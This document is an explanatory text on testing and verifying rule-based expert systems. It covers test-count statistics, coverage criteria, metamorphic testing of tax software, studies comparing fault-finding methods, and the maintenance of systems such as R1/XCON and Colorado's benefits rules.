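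Even when results are checked automatically, the runs may be slow. Remote Agent had about 611 documented tests before launch, roughly 570 of them in simulators that ran faster than real time. As the test equipment became more like the spacecraft, it got slower and more teams needed it, and the last two stages had one test each.

### How many tests would be enough

Even 20 yes-or-no inputs have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At five minutes each, an expert would need about 87,000 hours, or nearly 50 working years, to judge them all. The highway handbook's main example, PAMEX, a program that advises on road maintenance, has 327 rules and 20 input variables, some of which are numbers rather than yes-or-no answers.

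Counting combinations of rules instead of inputs gives smaller numbers at first. Thirty rules form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. If the order of firing can matter, there are 870 ordered pairs and 24,360 ordered triples. A fault may appear only when four or five rules fire in a chain.

A tester can estimate how often the program fails by running it on randomly chosen cases instead of every possible case. If it fails on a share *p* of cases, it will pass *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If all *n* tests pass, the tester can reject, at 95% confidence, every value of *p* that would make this result less than 5% likely.

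| Random tests passed, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

These limits apply to any software, whether it contains rules, heuristics or exact algorithms, and they mean that a small test can establish little. At a failure rate of 0.1%, an airline that makes 100 plans a day would get a bad one about every ten days, and it would need 3,000 tests without a failure to support even that rate. Strictly, the count starts again whenever someone changes the program.

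The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the inputs the program will receive in use, but the sample needn't be perfect. Menzies and Pecheur report an experiment in which Pasquini deliberately used wrong estimates of how often each input occurs. The errors distorted the reliability figures after a few tests but had a negligible effect after 1,000. Menzies and Pecheur caution that the program was not a complex AI system, which might need far more tests to compensate for such errors.

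For a desired requirement, some failures are acceptable. Gilstrap, in *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems*, considers it unreasonable to demand 100% success from an expert system, since no human expert achieves it. (That excuse doesn't extend to a minimum requirement such as balance.) The handbook from the Federal Highway Administration shows how to choose the sample size. Suppose a program succeeded on 93% of cases in a small trial, and its developers want to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%. They need

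*n* ≥ 0.93 × 0.07 / (0.03 / 1.96)² ≈ 278 cases.

The handbook misprints the value in brackets as 0.153 instead of 0.0153, but its answer is right. Even with 278 cases, the test may not support the claim, because if the true rate is exactly 93%, the new sample will come out below 93% about half the time.

None of these figures holds for hand-picked test cases. Barr warns that developers usually present the pass rate as if it applied to the whole rule base, when it applies only to the parts the tests exercised.

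### The case for fewer tests

Menzies and Cukic (1999), in *Intelligent Testing can be Very Lazy*, say that standard estimates of how many tests are needed are far too high. By the usual formula, a tester needs 4,603 random tests for a 99% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a thousand cases. Published recommendations for expert systems were mostly between 4 and 50 tests, and Menzies had used 40 for a system that controlled a chemical plant. They argue that these smaller numbers are often enough because the formula doesn't account for the structure of the program and its inputs.

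Real inputs often repeat. Avritzer and colleagues recorded the inputs to one expert system for 355 days and found only 857 different ones. A set of 26 carefully chosen inputs covered 99% of the others. Colomb studied a medical expert system with 10¹⁴ possible combinations, yet a table of 4,000 rows could hold every case from a year of use. A computer could run all 4,000 rows in an afternoon, though an expert could not judge the results that quickly.

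The other part is that a few inputs often control most of what a program does. Menzies and Pecheur call this the funnel assumption and list similar findings from scheduling, diagnosis and logic solvers. For example, if only three of 20 yes-or-no inputs affect the result, only eight cases matter, and 50 random tests have about a 99% chance of including all of them. But if an error is in a rule with ten yes-or-no conditions that must all be true, a random input fires the rule once in 1,024 tries on average. Fifty tests then have less than a 5% chance of firing it, and a 95% chance would take about 3,070 tests.

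Experiments by Menzies and others suggest that many programs are closer to the easy case. They used cause-and-effect models, such as one of a fishery in which investment affects the number of boats and the boats affect the fish. A program called HT4 found every consistent explanation of the known outcomes and kept the best one, while a cruder version picked one at random. In about 1.5 million runs on altered copies of the fishery model, the two never differed by more than 5.6% in how many outcomes they explained. A faster program, HT0, followed random chains of reasoning. On models small enough for HT4 to finish, HT0 reached 98% of the outputs that HT4 reached, and six random attempts found as much as 50 did.

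This is good evidence that a little random searching reaches most of what is reachable in such models, but weaker evidence that it finds errors, because two chains can lead to the same output and only one of them may be faulty. If both solvents and batteries send a pallet aft, a test with batteries reaches the output "aft" without testing the rule for solvents. The many test models were also variations on very few originals. Menzies and Cukic warn that their results describe average behaviour, which is the wrong guide for a safety-critical system, where the unusual case may be a disaster.

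Later work by the same researchers narrows the claim. In *When to Test Less*, Menzies and Cukic (2000) apply it to "many small-scale projects" and say that a program's shape helps determine whether quick testing is enough. In *Testing Systems That Change*, Menzies, Cukic and Singh (2000) sort programs by shape into groups that need from fewer than 100 tests to a million or more. So modest random testing is reasonable when few inputs control the result, rules have few conditions, cases in service resemble one another and an occasional failure is tolerable. A rule about diverting a flight with leaking cargo fails at least two of those conditions, because it is rarely needed and must work when it is.

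### A procedure for testing rules

Although rules have no paths, a tester can still measure which rules the tests have exercised. Rushby's two basic criteria are that every rule should fire in at least one test and fail to fire in at least one other. The second matters because a rule with a missing condition fires too often, and tests in which it should fire will never reveal this.

Barr goes further by drawing the rule base as a network that links inputs to intermediate conclusions and then to final ones. Her five measures ask whether the tests have reached:

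- every final conclusion;
- every intermediate conclusion as well;
- every possible pairing of an intermediate and a final conclusion;
- every possible pairing of an input and a final conclusion;
- every link in the network.

If the tests leave a gap in coverage, they may lack a type of case, or the untested rule may be unnecessary or impossible to trigger. When no recorded case fills the gap, the tester can construct one from the network and ask an expert whether it could really occur.

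The original three pallet rules show that full coverage is still a weak result. In this table, the clerk enters the need for cooling before the solvent.

| Test | Strategy | Rules that fire | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent only | Depth | 1, then 2 | Aft, correct |
| Cooling only | Depth | 3 | Forward, correct |
| Solvent and cooling | Depth | 1, then 2 | Aft, correct |
| Solvent and cooling | Breadth | 3, then 1 | Forward, wrong |

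The first two tests satisfy both of Rushby's criteria and all five of Barr's measures, and they reveal nothing wrong. The third test combines the two conditions and still passes. The fault appears only when the tester repeats that test under the breadth strategy, which runs the oldest match first. A more demanding procedure therefore has five steps:

1. Fire every rule. Random inputs are a cheap way to begin, followed by hand-made cases for the rules they miss.
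2. Make every rule fail to fire, preferably by changing one of its conditions at a time.
3. Cover every pair of input values.
4. Run each test under every conflict-resolution strategy the engine offers.
5. Make small changes to the inputs and look for large changes in the output.

For step 1, Rushby cites Ince and Hekmatpour's study of ten conventional programs. On average, 13 random inputs exercised 93% of a program's branches, and about three of the 13 would have given the same coverage. A tester can generate inputs until coverage stops rising, then give an expert only the smallest set that achieves that coverage. The discarded inputs may still expose errors, so someone should at least scan their outputs for implausible results, which is much quicker than judging how good each output is.

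Step 3 is cheaper than it sounds. Eight tests are enough to put every pair of 20 yes-or-no inputs through all four combinations:

- In the first test, every input is "no".
- In the other seven, each input is "yes" exactly four times, and no two inputs are "yes" in the same four tests. There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, so 20 inputs can all have different ones.

Any two inputs are both "no" in the first test. They are both "yes" in at least one other test, because two sets of four can't fit into seven tests without overlapping. Since the two sets differ, each input is also "yes" in some test where the other is "no". The number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, which is why NASA could cover all pairs of parameter values for Remote Agent's planner, as Menzies and Pecheur report. But eight tests can easily miss a fault that appears only when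 three inputs have particular values, and they are unlikely to fire a rule with ten conditions.

Step 4 is a substitute for a test mode that explores every order in which the rules could fire. Rushby wanted engines to have such a mode, but the expert-system tools of the time didn't offer one. If two strategies give different answers, the rules may still be acceptable, since two holds can be equally good for a pallet, so somebody has to decide case by case.

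The engine may also cause errors. The Federal Highway Administration expects that an engine that departs from standard logic will usually draw too few conclusions, for instance by stopping after the first. Testers notice a false conclusion more easily than a missing one, so each test should list every conclusion the rules ought to reach.

Step 5, sensitivity testing, reuses cases that an expert has already judged. With 50 such cases and 20 yes-or-no inputs, a program can reverse one input at a time and produce 1,000 new runs. The expert needs to review only the surprising results. Where rules carry confidence factors, numbers that express how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, testers should vary those as well. MYCIN's developers did this and found that the exact values made little difference, which was reassuring because nobody could have justified each number precisely.

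Rushby admits that this kind of test is biased towards smooth behaviour, even though some small differences ought to matter. If three pallets fill a hold to exactly its 10-tonne limit, adding 10 kg to one of them should force a different plan. He still expects a very different diagnosis to rest on additional evidence, and a tester can ask the expert what that evidence is.

### Testing when nobody knows the right answer

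A tester who doesn't know the correct output may still know how two outputs should compare. For example, a tester can check that a program gives the same result for sin(*x*) and sin(*x* + 2π) without looking up the sine. Checking such relations is called metamorphic testing. For the cargo planner, a tester can use Rushby's requirement that equivalent inputs produce equivalent outputs. The planner violates this requirement for pallet 7, and the tester can detect that without knowing which hold is right.

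Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, applied the method to US income tax. Working out the right tax for an arbitrary person takes legal and accounting expertise, and real tax returns are private. But the law implies many comparisons between similar people. For example, of two taxpayers who differ only in age, the older should never get the smaller refund. If *F*(*x*) is the refund for taxpayer *x*, with a negative value for tax owed, the relation is

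if *x* and *y* differ only in age and age(*x*) ≥ age(*y*), then *F*(*x*) ≥ *F*(*y*).

With legal and tax experts, the researchers wrote 16 relations from official tax publications and tested four yearly versions of OpenTaxSolver, an open-source program. It is conventional code, not a rule base, but it encodes the same sort of knowledge, and the method needs only inputs and outputs. For each relation, their tool generated a fictional taxpayer, changed the relevant details and compared the refunds before and after the change. For each of four relations about a credit for low earners, it generated between about 18,000 and 36,000 test cases in 15 minutes.

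One of these relations concerned married couples filing jointly. In 2020, a couple with an income above $56,844 could not receive the credit, so removing their claim from the form should have left the refund unchanged. The 2018 and 2019 versions passed this test, but the 2020 version failed it every time because it did not properly check whether the couple's income qualified. Other failures appeared when refunds were very close to zero, and after an update that let users choose an option explicitly.

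The tool also used a decision tree to separate the passed cases from the failed ones, which helped to locate a fault. Married people filing separately could not receive the credit in 2020 either, and the program mostly failed the test of that rule too. The tree showed that the program passed only when income was below $16,720 and the refund was below $80. Tests limited to taxpayers in that range would have missed the fault.

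When the tool found no failures, it required 90 passes to accept that at least 95% of the variations on a given taxpayer would pass. If the true share were below 95%, 90 straight passes would happen less than 1% of the time. The result applies only to variations on that one taxpayer.

A relation can't reveal an error that affects both outputs equally. A program that subtracted $100 from every refund would satisfy all the comparisons above. Relations can also become outdated when the law changes. In 2021, married people filing separately became eligible for the credit, so a tester who kept the old relation would have reported correct behaviour as a fault. And relations test only the parts of the law that someone thought to include. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues mention an earlier official study of tax software for 2005 that used just four invented taxpayers, some of them victims of Hurricane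 Katrina. Several programs had no questions about the special relief for those victims, which the study found because someone who knew about the relief had chosen that case.

Writing relations by hand is tedious, and language models now do some of it. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (2025) describes Synedrion, a system in which AI agents write tax software from legal documents and derive relations for testing it. Researchers also use relations to test language models themselves. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) surveys both kinds of work, including tests of chatbots and of programs that assign diagnosis codes to medical records. When agents write both the program and its tests, they may misread a provision the same way in both, and the program will then pass. A tax expert should therefore read the relations, which are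 much shorter than the program.

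## How many faults each method finds

Static checks, test runs and expert review can each find errors in a rule base. Researchers usually measure how many a method finds by planting known errors, called seeded faults, in a program, applying the method and counting how many of them it reveals. In *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, Preece could draw on only five studies of expert systems, two of which used real faults instead of planted ones.

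| Study | Program | Faults | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | 41 rules for diagnosing chip manufacturing | Planted | A simple static checker and two kinds of manual testing |
| SRI | 104 rules for an astronaut's flying backpack | Real | Static analysis and testing |
| Concordia | Five systems with 105 to 550 rules | Real | One static checker |
| SAIC | Two nuclear-power systems | Planted | People checking rules with and without tools |
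| Savoie | 207 rules for satellite batteries | Planted | Two static checkers and a testing tool |

### Minnesota: a program small enough to test completely

In *Comparative evaluation of expert system testing methods*, Kirani, Zualkernan and Tsai introduced faults at three stages of development: the specification, the design and the finished rules. Function-based tests use cases drawn from what the program is supposed to do, and structure-based tests use cases that exercise its parts. The table gives the share of faults each method found.

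| Method | Specification faults | Design faults | Implementation faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static checking | 38% | 27% | 19% |
| Structure-based tests | 54% | 68% | 74% |
| Function-based tests | 75% | 92% | 62% |

Testing easily found the most faults, but Preece points out that this program was small enough to test exhaustively. If testers can run every input and recognise every wrong answer, they will catch any fault that changes an answer, however rarely. With a larger program they can run only a sample, and 40 random tests have only an 18% chance of revealing a fault that affects one input in 200. A static checker examines every rule whatever the program's size, so its effectiveness falls less as the program grows.

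The static checker was also weak because it could only compare rules in pairs. The Minnesota figures are therefore poor evidence of how well a better checker would do, and they probably overstate how well testing works on large rule bases. They also do not show whether the methods found the same faults, so readers cannot tell how much a tester would have gained by using two of them.

### SRI: real errors in an astronaut's backpack

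Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, looked for existing errors in a program. The program was a demonstration prototype for NASA's Manned Maneuvering Unit, a backpack with 24 thrusters that let an astronaut fly outside the spacecraft. It compares the astronaut's commands with the signals going to the thrusters. If they disagree, it identifies which side of the control electronics has failed and switches to a backup.

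Rushby and Crow list eleven problems. A cross-referencing tool and a close reading of the rules found seven of them. Most of these were slips such as "thruster" for "thrusters", two rules with the same name, or facts the program recorded but never used. A more serious one was that four rules required the automatic attitude hold to be off when it should have been on.

Tests revealed three more problems. Rushby and Crow had divided the possible inputs into eleven classes, and the program failed on four of them. It looped endlessly if the astronaut gave no command. If there were several commands at once, it reported that everything was working without checking anything. In the other two classes, it reported a "coupled" failure (its diagnosis when both sides work in backup mode) before testing the second side, though it then tested that side and recovered correctly.

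The last problem appeared when they reversed the order of the rules in the file. After the program marks side A as suspect, one rule should test that side, and another should declare it good if the test finds nothing wrong. Both kinds of rule could be ready to fire at the same time, and the program worked only because CLIPS happened to fire the one that came earlier in the file first, which its documentation does not guarantee. With the order reversed, the program marked side A as suspect, never tested it and declared it good.

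Static analysis found the most problems, but the tests and the reordering found most of the dangerous ones. Counting all faults equally can easily lead to choosing the wrong method, because an inconsistent name wastes a reader's time, while a monitor that reports "working" without checking could leave an astronaut with a faulty thruster. We also can't calculate what fraction of the errors each method found, because nobody knows how many remained.

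The program was also an unusual expert system. Rushby and Crow concluded that it was not AI in any meaningful sense, since it followed a fixed procedure, and they reproduced its behavior in 100 lines of BASIC, compared with 1,500 lines in the original. Because the program's structure was simple, a static checker had few long chains of rules to examine.

### Concordia: COVER's warnings on four systems

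Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, ran COVER, the static checker that also looks for missing cases, on five rule bases, three of them in operational use. Preece, in *Building the Right System Right*, gives the number of anomalies for four of the five:

| | Backpack (NASA) | Choosing adhesive tape (a manufacturer) | Health-care planning (UK Health Service) | Fault diagnosis (Bell Canada) |
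|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 105 | 150 | 350 | 550 |
| Redundancy | 10 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Conflict | none | 4 | 40 | 10 |
| Circularity | none | none | 4 | none |
| Missing cases | none | 16 | 17 | none |

Preece reports that COVER detected genuine and potentially serious faults in every system, which is good evidence that such faults survive in programs people already rely on. But the 118 anomalies in the table aren't necessarily all errors, and the table doesn't show how many an expert confirmed.

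The backpack program is apparently the one that Rushby and Crow examined. Their tests had found an endless loop and a kind of input that no rule handled, but COVER later reported only ten redundancies. Unless the developers had fixed those faults in the meantime, a good static checker can give a nearly clean report on a program with serious faults.

### SAIC: engineers with and without tools

A checker's warnings are useful only if people can act on them. Miller, Hayes and Mirsky tested this in a three-day experiment, reported in *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* (1995). The 20 participants came from nuclear utilities, a regulator's training centre, a university and two contractors. Ten worked on a system for tracking emergency procedures in one type of reactor, and ten on a safety-assessment system for another type.

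All the participants learned four methods, which involved either tracing requirements to the rules or inspecting the rules for errors. Half worked by hand. The other half also received the output of a tool, either VERITE (an improved version of COVER) or MetaCheck. MetaCheck was only a simulation of a better checker that would also use engineering information about the systems.

According to Preece, participants using VERITE found 59% of the planted faults and those using MetaCheck found 69%. People with tools found almost twice as many faults as people without, which implies that unaided inspection found roughly a third. Tool users also made half as many false reports and took 18% less time, so they found about 2.4 times as many faults per hour (2 / 0.82).

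The difference is large, but each group had only five people. MetaCheck did not exist as a program, so its figure suggests how much extra engineering information might help. The experiment supports giving a tool to people who inspect rules, but it did not include testing, so it doesn't show that they should inspect rules instead of running tests.

### Savoie: three tools on the same faults

The most informative of the five studies is Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*. Their program, GIBUS, monitored the batteries of low-orbit satellites for the European Space Agency. Batteries that discharge too far can produce hydrogen and, in extreme cases, destroy the satellite. The experiment had four steps:

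1. The researchers took a version of GIBUS that its developers had already validated and treated it as correct.
2. Different people independently planted about 25 plausible faults each, which produced three faulty versions with 77 faults in all. They took care to ignore what the tools could detect.
3. The researchers ran a consistency checker, a completeness checker and a set of automatically generated tests on each version. They kept only the symptoms that did not also appear in the correct version.
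4. They traced each symptom to a fault with the help of the documentation, without looking at the correct version, and then compared their findings with the list of planted faults.

| Kind of fault | Planted | Consistency checker | Completeness checker | Tests | Found by any tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing slip | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong object | 13 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 13 |
| Wrong attribute | 12 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
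| Wrong value, in words | 14 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 13 |
| Wrong number | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty condition | 13 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Faulty conclusion | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Missing rule | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **77** | **30 (39%)** | **26 (34%)** | **25 (32%)** | **55 (71%)** |

The completeness checker was very simple. It assumed that some facts appear only in conditions because users enter them, some appear only in conclusions because they are final results, and the rest appear in both. If someone deleted the cargo planner's rule that solvent is flammable, "flammable" would appear only in a condition, and the checker would report that no rule concludes it. This is why it found five of the six missing rules, which the other two tools never did.

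Almost all wrong numbers went undetected. If a programmer types 18.4 metres instead of 14.8 as the rear limit for the centre of gravity, a static checker accepts it because 18.4 is a legal value. A test reveals the mistake only if its cargo's centre of gravity falls between the two values. The testing tool could generate cases at the limits of a range, but the researchers used only its random values.

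The researchers call the tools highly complementary. Omitting the consistency checker would have lost 8 of the 55 faults, omitting the tests 10, and omitting the completeness checker 13. However, more than one tool found 24 of the 55, or 44%. (Preece's later review puts this at under 29%, which does not match the study's own tables.) Three unrelated tools with the same individual success rates would on average find

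1 − (47/77 × 52/77 × 51/77) ≈ 73%

of the faults, or 56. The actual total was 55, so overall the tools complemented one another about as well as chance would predict. That is still a good reason to combine them, and for missing rules the specialisation was much stronger.

The methods differed more in human effort than in success rate. The table covers only the time spent analysing the results, and the last column assumes an eight-hour day.

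| Tool | Analysis per faulty version | Faults found per hour of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency checker | 2 hours | 5 |
| Completeness checker | 4 hours | about 2 |
| Tests | 2 days | about 0.5 |

The consistency checker took little effort to use because it named the rule and the part of the rule that looked wrong. A failed test shows only a wrong result, so someone has to trace back through the rules that led to it.

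The correct version made the faults easier to find than they would be in practice. It removed the false alarms, specified which facts the completeness checker should expect in each place, and supplied the right answer to every test. Experts would normally have to do all of this. The correct version also exposed numerical differences too small for an expert to notice.

Testing found 32% of the faults in the Savoie study and 54 to 92% in the Minnesota study. Much of the gap may come from coverage, because the largest Savoie test set had 38 cases and was designed to fire only 46% of the rules. If the faults were spread evenly over the rules, the tests found about 70% of the faults in the rules they were designed to fire (0.32 / 0.46), which is similar to Minnesota's result for structure-based tests.

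Test sets designed to cover more rules did not always find more faults. In one faulty version, the set designed to fire 46% of the rules found fewer faults than a set designed to fire 37.5%, and Preece and colleagues could not explain why.

### What developers said about their own systems

Few developers measured anything this carefully. In the early 1990s, NASA and IBM surveyed people who had worked on expert systems, mostly for diagnosis and mostly in aerospace. *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program* (Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert) reports 70 responses, 93% of them from developers. Of the systems, 52% had no documented requirements. Among respondents, 63% had trouble determining test coverage and 60% had trouble establishing that the knowledge was right.

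Yet 96% of those who gave an opinion thought their system was at least as reliable as typical conventional software, and 51% thought it was more reliable. Other answers in the same survey give reason to doubt this. In it, 79% of respondents had expected their system to be at least as accurate as the human expert, but they rated 62% of the systems as less accurate than the expert and 75% as less accurate than expected. Users gave these low ratings more often than developers did.

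The answers could all be true, because a program can run dependably and still give worse advice than an expert. But developers could not have counted departures from requirements that nobody had written down, so the 96% measures developers' confidence and is very weak evidence about reliability. The figure for missing requirements is more believable, since developers had little reason to say requirements were missing if they weren't.

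On the questionnaire, 44% of the developers said they used structural testing, which surprised Kelley and colleagues because it was supposed to be hard to apply to rules. In follow-up interviews, the researchers learned that many of these developers had written test cases they hoped would cover the important rules, but had not measured whether they did. The developers generally tested each rule as if it were independent, and the researchers saw no apparent attempt to cover interactions between rules.

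### How far to trust planted faults

Every kind of fault in the Savoie study is a local change to a correct program, such as a wrong value or a missing rule, but real errors are not always like that. None of the cargo planner's three pallet rules is wrong by itself, so misspelling a word in a correct rule base could not produce the fault with pallet 7. The backpack program's dependence on the order of its rules does not fit any of the study's eight kinds of fault either.

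The 71% success rate covers only slips in writing down knowledge, not errors in the experts' own beliefs. If the battery specialists were wrong about when a battery overheats, the "correct" version of GIBUS contained the same mistake, and a tool that reproduced it would have counted as right.

The five studies also differ too much to average into a general success rate. Preece notes that each used a different static checker and a slightly different definition of the planted faults, and that the programs ranged from a toy to a system too large to test exhaustively. Three faulty versions of one program are too few for statistical confidence, and the share of faults found at Savoie ranged from 62% in one version to 85% in another.

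Besides the five studies, there were experiments at Penn State, which Preece mentions in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*. Preece considered the evidence sparse and proposed a much larger study. Researchers would collect many types of expert system, define each checking method exactly, plant faults modelled on errors from real projects, and repeat the experiment often enough for reliable statistics. One obstacle was the difficulty of building realistic fault models, because knowledge engineers do not like to advertise their failures.

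None of this shows that rules are harder to check than other software. Preece thought knowledge of how well checking methods work in ordinary software engineering was "hardly much better". Recent proof projects leave a similar gap. The AI-assisted proof of the xv6 kernel uncovered ten bugs, but nobody can say what share that was because the total is unknown. Nor can anyone say whether good tests would have found the same bugs with less effort.

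### Combining the methods

The case for using several methods does not depend on any exact percentage. At Savoie, each tool found faults that the other two missed, and in the backpack program, tests exposed dangerous behaviour that reading the rules had not. For a rule base like the cargo planner's, the results suggest this order of work:

1. Run a consistency checker after every change. It takes the least analysis and points directly to the suspicious rule.
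2. List which facts users enter, which facts the rules derive and which are final results, then check that the rules agree with the list. This is the best way in these studies to notice a missing rule.
3. Compare every number with the manual or regulation it came from, and test values just inside and just outside each limit. Nine of the ten wrong numbers at Savoie escaped all three tools.
4. Give the checkers' reports to the experts who inspect the rules, since the SAIC participants found far more with such reports than without them.
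5. Run the tests after repairing what the cheaper methods found, because failed tests take longest to trace. Include an empty input, several requests at once and combinations of rules, and repeat some tests with the rules in a different order.

A team can also plant faults in a copy of its own program to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose an engineer plants 20 faults in the cargo planner's rules, and colleagues who don't know where they are find 14 of them, along with 7 real faults. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the colleagues also found about 70% of the real faults, so there were about 10 and 3 remain. If they are only half as easy to find, the colleagues found about 35% of them, so there were about 20 and 13 remain.

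The sample is also small. If colleagues find 14 of the 20, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, and that uncertainty alone would put the original number of real faults between 8 and 15. The estimate is too rough to justify releasing the planner, but if colleagues found only 5 of the 20, the team would know that its checks were not good enough.

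## Keeping a rule base correct after release

A sorting routine that meets its specification today will still meet it in ten years, because the specification covers only lists. The cargo planner's list of forbidden combinations has to match a regulation, which the issuing authority can change. After a new edition comes out, the unedited planner may produce illegal loads. It will still pass every check the airline ran, because its list still matches the edition named in its specification.

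Algorithms can also break when conditions change, but it took decades for lists to grow past the billion entries that broke binary search. Laws change much faster. In *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992) point out that amendments come routinely and at unpredictable intervals, which they thought had limited the practical use of such systems.

A rule in service can be wrong for three reasons, and each calls for a different check:

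- Wrong knowledge: the expert or manual was mistaken or left something out.
- Wrong encoding: the source was right, but the rule does not match it.
- Changed surroundings: the rule was right when someone wrote it, but the law, the product, a code or the way people work has since changed.

For changed surroundings, the damage depends on how quickly somebody notices:

average number of outdated rules = changes per year × average delay in years

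Suppose 15 of the planner's rules need changing each year, spread evenly over the year, and the airline reviews all its rules every January. Each change then waits six months on average, so an average of seven or eight rules are out of date at any time. Reviewing the rules every three months lowers that average to about two.

### R1's acceptance test

R1, the program that configured VAX computers for Digital, shows how much work can remain after release. Customers chose from about 400 components, so most orders were unique. R1 added missing parts to an order and drew diagrams of how the parts fitted together. R1's developer, John McDermott, recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981) that the first version had 250 rules and handled simple orders. He guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, because special situations took twice as many rules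 as the basic task.

In the autumn of 1979, Digital tested R1 on the company's 50 most recently booked orders. Six experts examined the results in batches of ten. After each batch, McDermott and a Digital engineer corrected the mistakes, and R1 configured the failed orders again with the next batch. The experts found 12 mistakes. They were impressed, because all but two concerned details finer than human configurers usually worked out. Digital began using R1 regularly in January 1980.

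Rushby, drawing on an account by Gaschnig and colleagues, reports that under the original, stricter plan, R1 was to configure a fresh set of 50 orders every three weeks until it was accurate enough. This account mentions 12 experts, not six. A year after the test, a human expert was still reviewing R1's configurations and altering 40 to 50% of them. Nobody knew whether the technicians who assembled the computers followed R1's detailed layouts at all.

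McDermott gives a similar figure with more detail. From May to December 1980, Digital's plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups:

- a wrong description of a component;
- a wrong rule;
- a missing rule;
- a mistake in the data that someone had entered;
- a misunderstanding by the person who filed the report.

Only the first three were faults in R1 or its data, so such faults affected roughly 24% of orders (three-fifths of 40%). That is no better than in the acceptance test, where R1 made 12 mistakes in 50 orders, which is also 24% if each was in a different order. People at Digital had expected R1 to configure at least 90% of orders correctly soon after the test. Even if the 50 orders were a random sample, 12 failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 13% to 38%, and nobody had measured how much the corrections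 helped.

The sample was also the latest orders rather than a random selection. Rushby calls this choice naive because many of the orders were trivial and nobody had looked for difficult ones. The experts disagreed about how to configure some orders, so the test had no settled standard.

Most of R1's early trouble therefore came from missing knowledge rather than decay. Some of that knowledge was missing because the experts insisted they had fully explained two parts of the task when they had not. McDermott believed them, so he wrote those parts as ordinary routines, which were later replaced by about 25 rules.

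By June 1980, the average order had significantly more components than when R1 was tested, so the 50 test orders no longer represented its work. In July, a manager complained that R1 completed incomplete orders, although doing so was one of the main reasons for building it. About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete, and the plants preferred to assemble what they could while they asked the customer about the rest. Comparing the rules with the experts' knowledge would not have revealed this problem, because the experts had described configuration correctly but the plants needed something else.

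### From 750 rules to 6,200

| Date | Rules | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Demonstration version |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special situations |
| June 1980 | 500 | Complete rewrite in a newer rule language |
| December 1980 | 850 | New abilities and corrections |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | More types of computer and new options |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Continued growth |

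The 1980 rewrite eliminated about 150 rules just by removing redundancy, generalising and simplifying. McDermott thought developers had to add knowledge step by step in such a field, but that this made the rule base convoluted and harder to understand. He expected R1 to need more than one rewrite. He also worried that its supporters at Digital saw it as a program that somebody would eventually finish, when it would always make occasional mistakes, as a human expert does.

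Upkeep also needed trained people. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984) describes how Digital learned that it could not simply keep running R1 as Carnegie Mellon had delivered it. Digital's engineers needed about a year, and much help from the university, before they could maintain the program, which Digital called XCON. Digital later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train maintainers for its expert systems.

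Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 12 every working day. If each change had waited a week, about 60 would have been outstanding at any time. Soloway and colleagues considered XCON's performance satisfactory but found the program increasingly hard to change. The "maintenance nightmare" that Parnas had read about was therefore real, but the program was still useful.

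According to *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991), one major difficulty was that nobody had clearly specified what each rule was for. The cargo planner might have a rule that puts light pallets in the forward hold, and a maintainer can't tell from the rule whether its author wanted better balance or faster unloading. If the aim was balance, the rule should be removed when the airline buys a different aircraft, but if it was faster unloading, the rule should perhaps stay.

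Digital therefore developed a new rule language, RIME, and began to rewrite XCON in it. Bachant (1988) presents RIME as a programming method that helps engineers design an expert system, but admits that after years of daily use, Digital still did not understand XCON's task well enough to design a tool for collecting the knowledge. Digital also divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise. Soloway and colleagues assessed the redesign's potential while engineers were still writing the new version, so their work does not show that maintenance became cheaper.

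AT&T faced nearly the same rate of change in some of its telephone equipment and organised the knowledge differently. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993), in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, explain that staff had copied facts from the official engineering drawings into paper guides, spreadsheets and small programs, which often became obsolete. AT&T's new program, PROSE, kept one description of each product and used it for price quotes, factory orders and checks of customers' own designs. The description language detected many contradictions as soon as someone entered them. But the engineers still could not control when a product changed, so they needed early warning from its designers.

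### Colorado's benefits rules

The Colorado Benefits Management System used rules in decision tables to help decide who qualified for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance, mainly for people with low incomes) and other benefits. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between September 2004 and April 2007. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law. Another cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. Others were too generous, such as one that gave food stamps to college students who did not work the required 20 hours a week.

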